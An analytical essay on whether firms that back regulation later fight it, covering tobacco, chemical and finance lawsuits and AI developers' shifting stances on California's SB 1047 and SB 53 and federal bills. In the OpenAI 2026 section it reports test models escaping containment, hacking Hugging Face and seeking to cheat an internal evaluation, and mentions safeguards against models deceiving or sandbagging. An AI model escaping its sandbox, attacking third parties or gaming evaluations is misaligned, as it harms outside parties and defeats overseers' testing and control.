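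In early December 2026, the banking groups decided to withdraw their lawsuit because the Fed had become much more transparent, according to *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. They were still asking for changes to how the Fed's stress-test models estimate fees and other non-interest income.

The withdrawal is consistent with what the groups said they wanted in 2024. Groups that opposed stress tests altogether would have had little reason to withdraw. But public comment gives banks a regular opportunity to argue for milder scenarios and lower loss estimates. Outsiders can comment too, but most comments will come from industry if these consultations resemble those on the EPA's air pollution rules.

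The groups never endorsed secret models, so they did not break their word by suing over them. But their support for stress testing was so general that they could hardly have contradicted it. ABA could truthfully say it supports stress testing even if the test's recession were too mild to affect any bank's capital. Supporting a particular level of severity would have been a real commitment, because the Fed could then have held the banks to it when the results were expensive.

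## How can hypocrisy, bad drafting and reasonable disagreement be told apart?

Each explanation calls for a different response. If a firm fights a law because the text is faulty, Congress or the agency should correct the text. If the firm and its regulator honestly disagree about the evidence, they need a better way to settle the question. If the firm never meant to accept the law, legislators should give its next endorsement less weight. A firm can also make a good argument and a bad one in the same lawsuit, as Philip Morris USA did over cigarette warnings, so it makes more sense to judge each argument than the firm as a whole.

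### Can a company be a hypocrite?

The case for hypocrisy rests largely on timing, because a firm gets credit for endorsing a bill years before its duties take effect. A firm that never intended to accept those duties could praise the law's aim, help pass it and then challenge the expensive parts.

In *For Corporate Hypocrisy*, Fairfax (2025), a law professor, thinks people use the phrase "corporate hypocrisy" too broadly, for any inconsistency between a corporation's public words and its actions, and distinguishes four kinds. The article is about corporate statements on social issues such as racism and climate change, but the categories also suit statements about regulation.

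- **Historical:** the firm's statement conflicts with its past conduct, as when Philip Morris endorsed FDA regulation after fighting it in court.
- **Misaligned:** the firm does not realise what its statement requires, or people disagree about what it requires.
- **Siloed:** the person who speaks for the firm does not know what colleagues are doing.
- **Pure:** the speaker knows that the statement contradicts the firm's conduct and that the firm has no plan to change.

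Pure hypocrisy always involves an intention to mislead, and Fairfax compares it to lying. It is the kind of hypocrisy that best matches the accusation that a firm never wanted a law to constrain it. A firm with a bad history may simply have changed its mind, and what is called misaligned hypocrisy is sometimes just reasonable disagreement.

Intent is hard to establish in a company with thousands of employees. The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued that organisations produce hypocrisy to cope with people who want incompatible things. *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (Brunsson, 1986) describes a city whose leading politicians ranked 44 investment projects before an election and put a new school first. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school second to last. The budget left it out, and the only project the city carried out the following year was a new town hall.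 The politicians met the demand for a school with promises and budgeted for some other projects instead.

The same politicians drew up both lists, but Brunsson thought an organisation could be inconsistent even if none of its members were, because different departments may talk, decide and produce. *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (Brunsson, 1989) extended the argument to organisations generally. On this account, conflict between what an organisation says and what it does can help it survive.

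A company may endorse a law and later sue over the rule that applies it without anyone involved having been untruthful. For example, a food manufacturer's public affairs office might endorse a labelling law to stay on good terms with legislators. Two years later, factory managers report that the labels will cost more than expected, the legal department finds a weak point in the agency's rule, and the company sues.

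This defence is weaker if senior managers knew about both decisions. Fairfax argues that companies have some responsibility to check their statements against their conduct, and notes that American corporate law expects directors to set up systems that keep them informed. Some firms may keep departments apart so that executives can avoid knowing. A chief executive is also unlikely to overlook a lawsuit against a federal regulator. If senior managers stand by both the endorsement and the suit, it seems fair to treat the inconsistency as the firm's choice.

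A firm can more plausibly plead ignorance when its trade association, rather than the firm itself, contests a rule. Companies may pay dues to groups such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce without agreeing with every position, according to Roll Call's *Companies often don't match climate talk and lobbying, study says* (2022). It also reports a study by the sustainability group Ceres, which found that few of the firms it analysed had examined their associations' climate policies. The excuse is weaker if a firm never checked its association's positions, because it chose not to find out.

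Brunsson also argued that talk in one direction compensates for action in the opposite one, so that an endorsement relieves the pressure to act on it. *Timely Hypocrisy* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020) objects that this overlooks how public ideals can change what an organisation's members and critics expect of it, and that conduct may follow. If so, the gap between a firm's endorsement and its behaviour should narrow over time. Some employers that at first only accommodated Social Security did come to accept it, but Philip Morris has resisted graphic warnings for about 25 years.

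### Which drafting faults excuse a firm?

A firm can most convincingly blame bad drafting when the law it endorsed seemed to require one thing and the agency then demanded another. How far this excuses the firm depends on who was at fault for the mismatch.

Some statutory text is vague because nobody settled the point. Legislators usually write in general terms to cover whole categories of conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service, and those terms can be hard to apply to a particular case. In Gluck and Bressman's survey of congressional staffers, 92% said lack of time was a cause of ambiguity. The Supreme Court suggested in *Loper Bright* that "many or perhaps most statutory ambiguities may be unintentional". A firm that supported a law with such a gap could be honestly surprised by how the agency filled it.

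With **deliberate compromise wording**, the negotiators left the point open on purpose, so there is no mistake to correct, and a lawsuit continues their negotiation. The firm isn't breaking a promise, but it can hardly claim to be surprised, especially if its own lobbyists discussed the phrase. Early drafts and negotiators' notes may show whether a gap was deliberate, but the final text usually does not.

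In cases of **agency overreach**, the statute is reasonably clear and the agency goes beyond it. For example, FDA guidance treated a cigarette with a new label as a new product. In *Philip Morris USA v. FDA* (2016), the court noted that Congress had defined a "tobacco product" by its physical characteristics and defined its "package" separately, and that federal law already had a definition of "label". A firm that endorsed the statute had no reason to expect the FDA's interpretation.

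In Gluck and Bressman's survey, 99% of staffers said that drafters intend agencies to settle details of implementation, and 93% said the same of gaps within an agency's expertise. Only 28% said so of major policy questions, and 38% of questions of major economic significance. A supporter's complaint of overreach is therefore more believable if the agency decided something large, such as whether to regulate the terms of private investment contracts, than if it decided a detail. But firms and agencies will often disagree about which questions are large.

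### How can people who share an aim disagree?

Two people can agree that a law should prevent deaths and still disagree about cost, proof and method. Suppose a statute tells an agency to protect factory workers from a toxic dust "as far as is reasonable". The agency proposes a ventilation system that would cost $40 million and prevent an estimated five deaths. The manufacturer prefers respirators, which would cost $6 million and prevent three.

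Ventilation costs $8 million for each death it prevents, so it seems worth buying if the agency considers $10 million reasonable. But it costs $34 million more than respirators and prevents only two more deaths, which is $17 million for each additional death prevented. By that calculation, the manufacturer is right under the agency's own standard.

Suppose the evidence comes from animal studies, and the agency's scientists think the dust is twice as dangerous as the manufacturer's scientists do. By the agency's estimate, ventilation would prevent ten deaths and respirators six. The additional cost of ventilation would then fall to $8.5 million per additional death prevented, which would make the agency right. The answer could change again if workers often take their respirators off.

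This dispute can end up in court even if both sides are honest. The phrase "as far as is reasonable" leaves open how to compare the options, whose estimate to use and how often workers will wear the equipment. Even if Congress had written the $10 million figure into the law, the scientific disagreement would remain.

Fairfax describes a similar dispute over the asset manager BlackRock, which declined to back certain shareholder proposals on climate change despite its public commitment to act on the issue. Critics called this hypocrisy. BlackRock replied that it preferred to press companies privately, and there is some evidence that such pressure works. But outsiders cannot easily check what happens in private meetings. It is similarly hard to check a firm's claim that it shares a law's aim and rejects only the agency's method, unless the firm publishes its evidence.

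A firm's lawsuits can favour its profits even when its disagreements with the agency are sincere. Its scientists may think the agency is too strict on some points and too lenient on others, but the firm will probably sue only over the points that cost it money.

### What evidence separates the explanations?

One test is whether the contested duty was already in the bill when the firm gave its support. If it was, the firm can't easily blame the drafting. It may have planned to fight the duty, or accepted it reluctantly to get a bill it found tolerable. A reservation stated at the time counts in the firm's favour, provided it concerned the same duty. Fairfax cites research that companies seem less hypocritical when they admit their failures and show that they are willing to bear costs.

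**The remedy** a firm requests is also evidence of its motives. A narrow remedy corrects the fault and leaves the protection in place, whereas a broad one disables the rule. But lawyers routinely ask for more than they expect to get. In the 2016 label case, the companies also argued that the court should cancel the guidance because the FDA had not held a comment period. The court cancelled only the part on labels. What the firm does after it wins may therefore be better evidence, because a supporter of the law should want the agency to issue a lawful replacement soon.

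A sincere supporter should also be able to propose another way to provide the same protection. In the dust example, respirators would qualify only if they prevented about as many deaths as ventilation. Lower cost alone is not enough, and neither is a promise of further study.

A more demanding test is whether the firm keeps the same reading of the law when that reading costs it money. A cigarette company that says Congress fixed the number of health warnings at nine should object if the FDA requires only six. A firm that always picks the cheaper reading of an unclear phrase is probably not trying to follow what Congress wrote. This test can rarely be applied, because regulators seldom make mistakes in the firm's favor.

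**Private documents** can provide the most direct evidence, but they need careful reading. *Court opens door to FDA authorizing "Teddy Bear" cigarettes* (Glantz, 2016) contrasts the tobacco companies' position in the label case with their own research, which found that "a package change can create a 'new' product". Glantz, a prominent critic of the industry, thinks the court was wrong to ignore this. The contradiction is not clear-cut, because the marketers meant that smokers experience the cigarette differently, while the lawyers were interpreting a statutory definition. But the research shows that the companies understood why a health agency would care about labels.

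Documents can also reveal opposition that a firm has concealed. *Hiding in the Shadows*, a study of Philip Morris's campaign against ingredient disclosure rules in Massachusetts, found that the company polled the public to learn which other industries it could most effectively draw into the dispute. The company wanted local opposition to look broad. Without the documents, an observer might have taken those industries' objections as independent evidence that the rules were flawed.

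Sometimes a firm's private position is friendlier to regulation than its public one. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* describes a 1999 internal Philip Morris presentation, made when the company was still fighting the FDA's authority in court. The presentation suggested that it would be "desirable to work with regulators" on some unresolved scientific questions. This could mean that the company was becoming more willing to accept regulation, that it wanted to influence the science, or both.

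### How do the cases compare?

The table applies these tests to the main disputes in tobacco, chemicals, drugs and finance. A question mark means the available record does not provide an answer.

| Dispute | Duty visible when firm gave support? | Narrow remedy? | Equal protection offered? | Same reading when costly? | Private documents | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris USA, graphic warnings | Yes | No | ? | ? | Company opposed graphics around 2001 | Hypocrisy |
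| Philip Morris USA, label changes | No | Partly | ? | ? | Research treated packs as part of the product | Agency overreach |
| ACC, methylene chloride | Partly | No | Partly | ? | ? | Disagreement about method |
| PMA, proof for older drugs | Yes | No | No | ? | ? | Hypocrisy or disagreement about proof |
| Small pharmacies, drug tracing | Yes | Yes | Partly | ? | ? | Possibly an unrealistic deadline |
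| SIFMA, retirement advice | No | No | Partly | ? | ? | Disagreement about method and regulator |
| MFA, private fund rules | No | No | ? | ? | ? | Agency overreach |
| Banking groups, stress tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Disagreement about method |

Some of these entries are debatable. ACC is marked "partly" because the Act contained the disputed phrase but not the EPA's way of applying it, and because protective equipment might achieve some of what the EPA's bans would. The verdict on graphic warnings covers only the pictures, since people can reasonably disagree about the number of warnings. SIFMA and the banking groups had not endorsed the specific rules they challenged, so their challenges were less of a reversal.

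The column on costly readings is empty because none of these disputes clearly required a firm to apply its own interpretation at a loss. ACC's consistent view of the chemicals law does not belong there, because that view has generally meant fewer restrictions on its members.

Only the tobacco rows have private documents, because legal settlements forced the companies to release them. The evidence of hypocrisy is therefore strongest for tobacco. The other industries may have behaved better, or may only look better because their memos are still private.

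### What can lawsuits and case histories not prove?

A firm's victory in court shows that the rule had a legal fault, but it doesn't show why the firm sued. The FDA's warnings failed in court in Georgia because data were missing, and the data would have been missing whatever Philip Morris USA thought of the warnings. Likewise, a firm that loses has not necessarily acted in bad faith. Courts can also change their standards, as they did with *Loper Bright*, while a firm's motives stay the same.

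A court victory may not even show what Congress meant. In the dispute over generic drug names, the judge reasoned that Congress would not have included a word that added nothing to the requirement, an assumption lawyers call the rule against superfluities. Gluck and Bressman, in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, report that many congressional drafters know this rule but consciously reject it in favour of political or other considerations, so a judge who relies on it may reach a result that the law's supporters never agreed to.

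**A firm's lawyers may challenge any legally weak rule, whatever the firm's leaders believe.** Managers who sincerely support a law may still feel they owe it to shareholders to fight a costly rule that a court would probably strike down. A lawsuit is good evidence of insincerity only if insincere supporters are much more likely to file one than sincere supporters are.

Suppose that half of a law's supporters are insincere. If the agency's rule has an obvious legal flaw, 60% of the insincere supporters sue, and so do 50% of the sincere ones. The probability that a firm that sues is insincere is then

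0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%

which is barely higher than the 50% for supporters in general. If the rule is legally sound, perhaps 30% of the insincere supporters sue for the sake of delay, but only 5% of the sincere ones do. The probability becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05) ≈ 86%

These numbers are invented, but they show why suing over a sound rule damages a firm's reputation for sincerity more than suing over a flawed one. A firm that wins in court may therefore have revealed less about its motives than one that loses.

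**Cases chosen because a firm seemed to change sides cannot show how often firms do so.** The table has eight disputes. If only 16 firms and associations had ever endorsed laws like these, half of them would have contested the law's application, but if 800 had, the share would be 1%. Firms that endorse a law and then comply seldom make the news, and their compliance doesn't lead to court opinions.

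To measure how common reversal is, a researcher would first have to list every firm that publicly endorsed a set of laws, and only then look at what those firms did next. The researcher could compare them with similar firms that had opposed the same laws. If supporters contested the rules as often as opponents, knowing that a firm had endorsed a law would not help predict whether it would later contest the rules.

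Even this study would miss firms that weaken a rule in private meetings or have a trade association do it for them. Court records also give a biased picture of what causes these disputes, because firms prefer to sue when they expect to win. Cases that reach a judgment therefore probably involve faulty rules more often than disputes that are settled quietly.

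## Did AI developers who called for regulation support the bills that followed?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for a licensing system in 2023 and opposed California's first major AI safety bill a year later. By August 2026, it was asking California to strengthen a later law that it had also resisted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has supported more legislation than OpenAI but has also asked for weaker terms. Most of these disputes were over bills that had not passed, so they are not strictly cases of a firm backing a law and then fighting its application. They are still a good test of whether a developer's general call for regulation predicts its position on a particular bill.

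### From licensing to preemption

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a new agency with the power to license AI models above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from developers that did not meet safety standards. He also asked for independent audits and wanted Congress to spare smaller companies. The political mood favoured regulation at the time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report, notes that the federal government has since actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

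The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and in June 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the draft. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses, but Altman's licensing plan would have regulated the model itself. The paper does not show that OpenAI went back on his proposal, because it came before his testimony and GPT-3 may have been too weak to need a licence. About a week after testifying, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

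California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was a closer test because it shared some of Altman's aims. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a frontier model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's successor by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

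OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter. It argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once a bill was proposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California needed safety protocols but wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI systems were developing.

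A preference for federal rules fits Altman's testimony, which proposed a federal agency. If OpenAI objected mainly because the rules were not federal, it should have gone on to support comparable federal rules. Instead, in March 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary arrangement. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reports that developers that let a federal institute review their models would be protected from liability, including through preemption of state rules on frontier model security. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

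According to Fortune (2025), 741 state AI bills were pending that month. OpenAI had good reason to worry about so many bills, but this explains only why it wanted preemption, since a mandatory federal licence with preemption would have solved the same problem.

California's second attempt, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), was much milder. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Several states had turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it in September 2025. A month earlier, the company had warned the governor about the burden of compliance, writing that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

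OpenAI's objection was weak because the Assembly committee had already proposed in July to cover only developers that had more than $100 million in annual revenue and had used an extraordinary amount of computing power. The final law set the revenue threshold for having to publish a safety framework at $500 million. The committee listed two trade associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce and other groups opposed the bill unless it was amended. These positions do not show what each member company wanted.

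### What OpenAI asked for in 2026

OpenAI became friendlier to state laws before its models caused any public incident. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, July 15, 2026) praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It called the strategy of having states adopt similar safeguards that later become a national standard "reverse federalism". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes this as a backup plan that Lehane adopted because the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing.

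The Illinois law goes beyond California's requirements by mandating third-party audits. OpenAI supported it, which pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored California's SB 53 and often criticises the company.

In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI disclosed the hack although SB 53 did not require it to report an incident of this kind.

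On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that developers are still training or evaluating. The change would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* points out that Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks eighteen days earlier.

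The request would have closed a gap in the law. But California's legislature was in the last days of its session, so OpenAI ran little risk that the request would quickly become binding. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to many policymakers. He also found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny".

Altman and other AI chief executives called for federal rules in September, and OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objected that well-resourced developers already did everything OpenAI wanted the rules to require.

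In June, OpenAI had also published a blueprint for federal rules that included liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that liability would give the other duties force, but that the blueprint stated it only as a single principle. A company can easily endorse such a principle because lawmakers have yet to decide who could sue, for what and for how much.

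### Would stricter rules burden OpenAI's rivals?

Critics also suspect OpenAI of trying to raise its rivals' costs. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues that stricter rules would protect established developers from smaller ones, because new companies would have to pay for more safety staff and monitoring (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He also thinks the protections may be necessary.

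OpenAI says it wants to raise the standard of safety across the industry. It also says its new safeguards have required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the law required only what OpenAI already does, OpenAI's costs would hardly rise while its competitors' might, so it could easily gain in the way Kennard's model of climate lobbying describes.

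OpenAI would have the same incentive if it were sincere, because careless competitors could overtake it or cause an accident. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that Elon Musk's xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

Kimura's concern about small companies is less convincing for SB 53 as it stands, since most of them fall below its revenue threshold. OpenAI's large competitors are the developers most likely to bear new costs, and some of them may already have similar safeguards. The concern would be more convincing if California extended the duties to smaller developers or if Congress wrote them into a national law without a high threshold.

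### Anthropic's public proposals and its leaked bill

Anthropic took a middle position on SB 1047. In July 2024, it offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it to limit the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred and to remove a proposed regulator. The legislature made many of the changes Anthropic sought. In August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not formally endorse it.

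The request to limit early enforcement was substantial, because a penalty imposed after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state might order the wrong ones.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. This was firmer support than OpenAI gave, but it committed Anthropic to little that was new, since the company said the bill would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed.

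By 2026, Anthropic was publicly asking for more regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compared the policy proposals of five developers, found that Anthropic wanted a new agency that could test frontier models and block the release of any that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also opposed preemption of state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal.

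On October 16, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would have made blocking a model much harder than the public proposal suggested. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and prove the model was dangerous. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators.

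This would reverse the usual order, in which the agency acts first and the company then sues. If a case took two months, a developer could presumably keep selling the model during that time unless the judge granted a temporary order.

The draft would also have overridden state frontier AI laws, including SB 53, and given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for safe models or for evaluators. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. A month earlier, Anthropic had been sceptical of Senate talks that OpenAI supported. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups thought those talks risked letting the industry police itself.

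Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. Hashim says "a capricious executive branch" had targeted the company, and an administration could punish its critics by blocking their models. But this does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of releasing it. The draft did improve on an earlier House bill in some ways, with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

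After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the promise. Anthropic wrote the draft for lawmakers, not for publication, so the draft may be better evidence than the public framework of what the company would accept. But Anthropic may also have chosen mild terms to attract votes.

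State proposals have also divided the two companies. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois therefore did not determine its position on more frequent audits elsewhere.

### Musk, Google, Microsoft and Meta

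Elon Musk supported SB 1047. In August 2024, he wrote on X that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill, and that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. The bill would have covered his company, xAI, if it trained a large enough model. It would also have covered OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

Google has proposed an industry-funded body under government supervision. Developers would certify to this body that they had followed safety procedures before releasing a significantly more capable model. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Google presents this as certification rather than as a government power to block releases. At first, auditors would mainly check whether a company had followed its own process.

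Microsoft, like Altman, called for licensing in 2023. Its blueprint proposed that a new regulator license both powerful models and the data centres used to train them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has more recently criticised the existing regulatory patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

Meta opposes government review of AI models before release, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. He proposes that companies instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. A lawsuit by Meta against a review requirement would be consistent with this position.

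### The federal bills pending in December 2026

Three bills would test these positions. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Conditions for developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
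| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revision by Rep. Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | Sen. Adam Schiff announced it on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards and liability for some unintended actions by models | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

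Developers' positions on these texts were still unclear in early December. OpenAI had backed part of an earlier FRONTIER Act, which *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced in July. On September 15, OpenAI's Lehane supported the act's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

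The July version would have preempted new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. OpenAI asked for preemption in 2025, so its support for the earlier audits does not show that it would accept the revision.

Anthropic's public framework is closer to the three bills than its leaked draft is, because the public version would let an agency block a release. Microsoft's 2023 plan resembles the MONITOR Act's licensing system. Google's proposal for self-certification would conflict with that system, and Meta's objection to review before release would conflict with the SAFE AI Act as well. These are inferences from general proposals, and OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 shows that such inferences can be wrong.

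The SAFE AI Act also addresses a request from the industry's staff. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The draft act would let a federal testing centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

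Executives who signed the statement could still object to the draft, because the statement asked for an international effort and American limits alone might help foreign competitors. The draft's sponsors also want the Act to be "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so companies would not get the single national rule that many of them want.

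### Money in elections

Some developers and their executives also fund political campaigns. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national framework over state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law.

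OpenAI has since praised the New York law. Brockman's donation was personal, so it does not prove that the company's support is insincere. But he is one of its most senior managers, and by early December 2026 he and Altman had jointly called for standards to keep people in control of AI. It is reasonable to ask whether he wants the committee to support candidates who would pass such standards.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into committees that support candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections. These donations fit the companies' public positions, but a donation to a campaign group rarely shows what the donor thinks of a particular clause. In Hashim and colleagues' newsletter, Veronica Irwin expects AI spending in the 2028 election to far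 exceed that in the 2026 midterms.

### Which changes followed new evidence?

New evidence about safety doesn't easily explain why OpenAI supported mandatory licensing in 2023 but a voluntary arrangement in 2025. Its models had become more capable, which under Altman's original proposal was a reason for more oversight. But the new administration was much less interested in regulating AI. OpenAI may have concluded that licensing could no longer pass, but it could still have opposed preempting state laws without binding federal rules to replace them.

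The company seems to have supported state laws in 2026 mainly as a strategic accommodation. Its support came after the federal effort had stalled and before the Hugging Face hack became public. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted in August that some companies now asking for regulation had tried less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws.

The August request is the most likely example of a change of mind based on evidence. It came within a month of the hack and covered almost exactly what had gone wrong. However, lawmakers had already anticipated the danger, since SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began. The Next Web also reported that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the hack. If managers knew this when they praised the existing laws in July, the publicity may have influenced them more than the evidence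 did. The request also improved OpenAI's reputation and could burden its competitors, and public information does not show which motive mattered most.

Anthropic need not have changed its mind between expressing reservations about SB 1047 and endorsing SB 53, because SB 53 was much closer to what it had wanted. Anthropic's leaked draft is harder to interpret, because the administration's treatment of the company was new evidence about the danger of giving officials too much power, but the company also had a commercial interest in making its models harder to block. Musk's support for SB 1047 fits both his long-standing warnings about AI and his rivalry with OpenAI.

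## What have AI developers contested since AI laws took effect?

Elon Musk's xAI has sued to block AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota. OpenAI has disputed accusations that it broke California's SB 53, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI under older laws. European regulators have begun to question OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act. These disputes show how developers behave once an AI law applies to them, although few concern a law the developer had supported.

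### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to:

- publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks
- follow that framework and make no misleading statements about doing so
- report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them.

Under California's AI safety law, a catastrophic risk is an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent.

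Under SB 53, each developer writes the framework it must follow. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer therefore can't blame Congress or an agency for unclear wording in its framework, as companies could in the tobacco and chemical disputes.

This arrangement also gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one company commits to having two outside teams test every model before release, while another commits to "appropriate testing". If each then uses only one outside team, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not.

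### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need extra safeguards?

The first public dispute over SB 53 began in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which classifies the risks of its models. The framework called for safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

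OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, the company said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

| Cyber risk | Long-range autonomy | Safeguards needed, on the Midas Project's reading | Safeguards needed, on OpenAI's reading |
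|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes | No |
| High | Uncertain | Yes | Depends on OpenAI's judgement |

The last row may best describe the actual case. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

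OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to commit sabotage. But the company could have clarified the text before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the framework ambiguous and complained that OpenAI had neither followed it nor updated it before the release. If developers could settle every doubt about their frameworks in their own favour after a release, the duty to follow those frameworks would constrain them very little.

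California's attorney general enforces the law. His office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model would receive a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier had its own safeguards.

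In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. The company had published no tier ratings for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. With four ratings missing for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing rating did.

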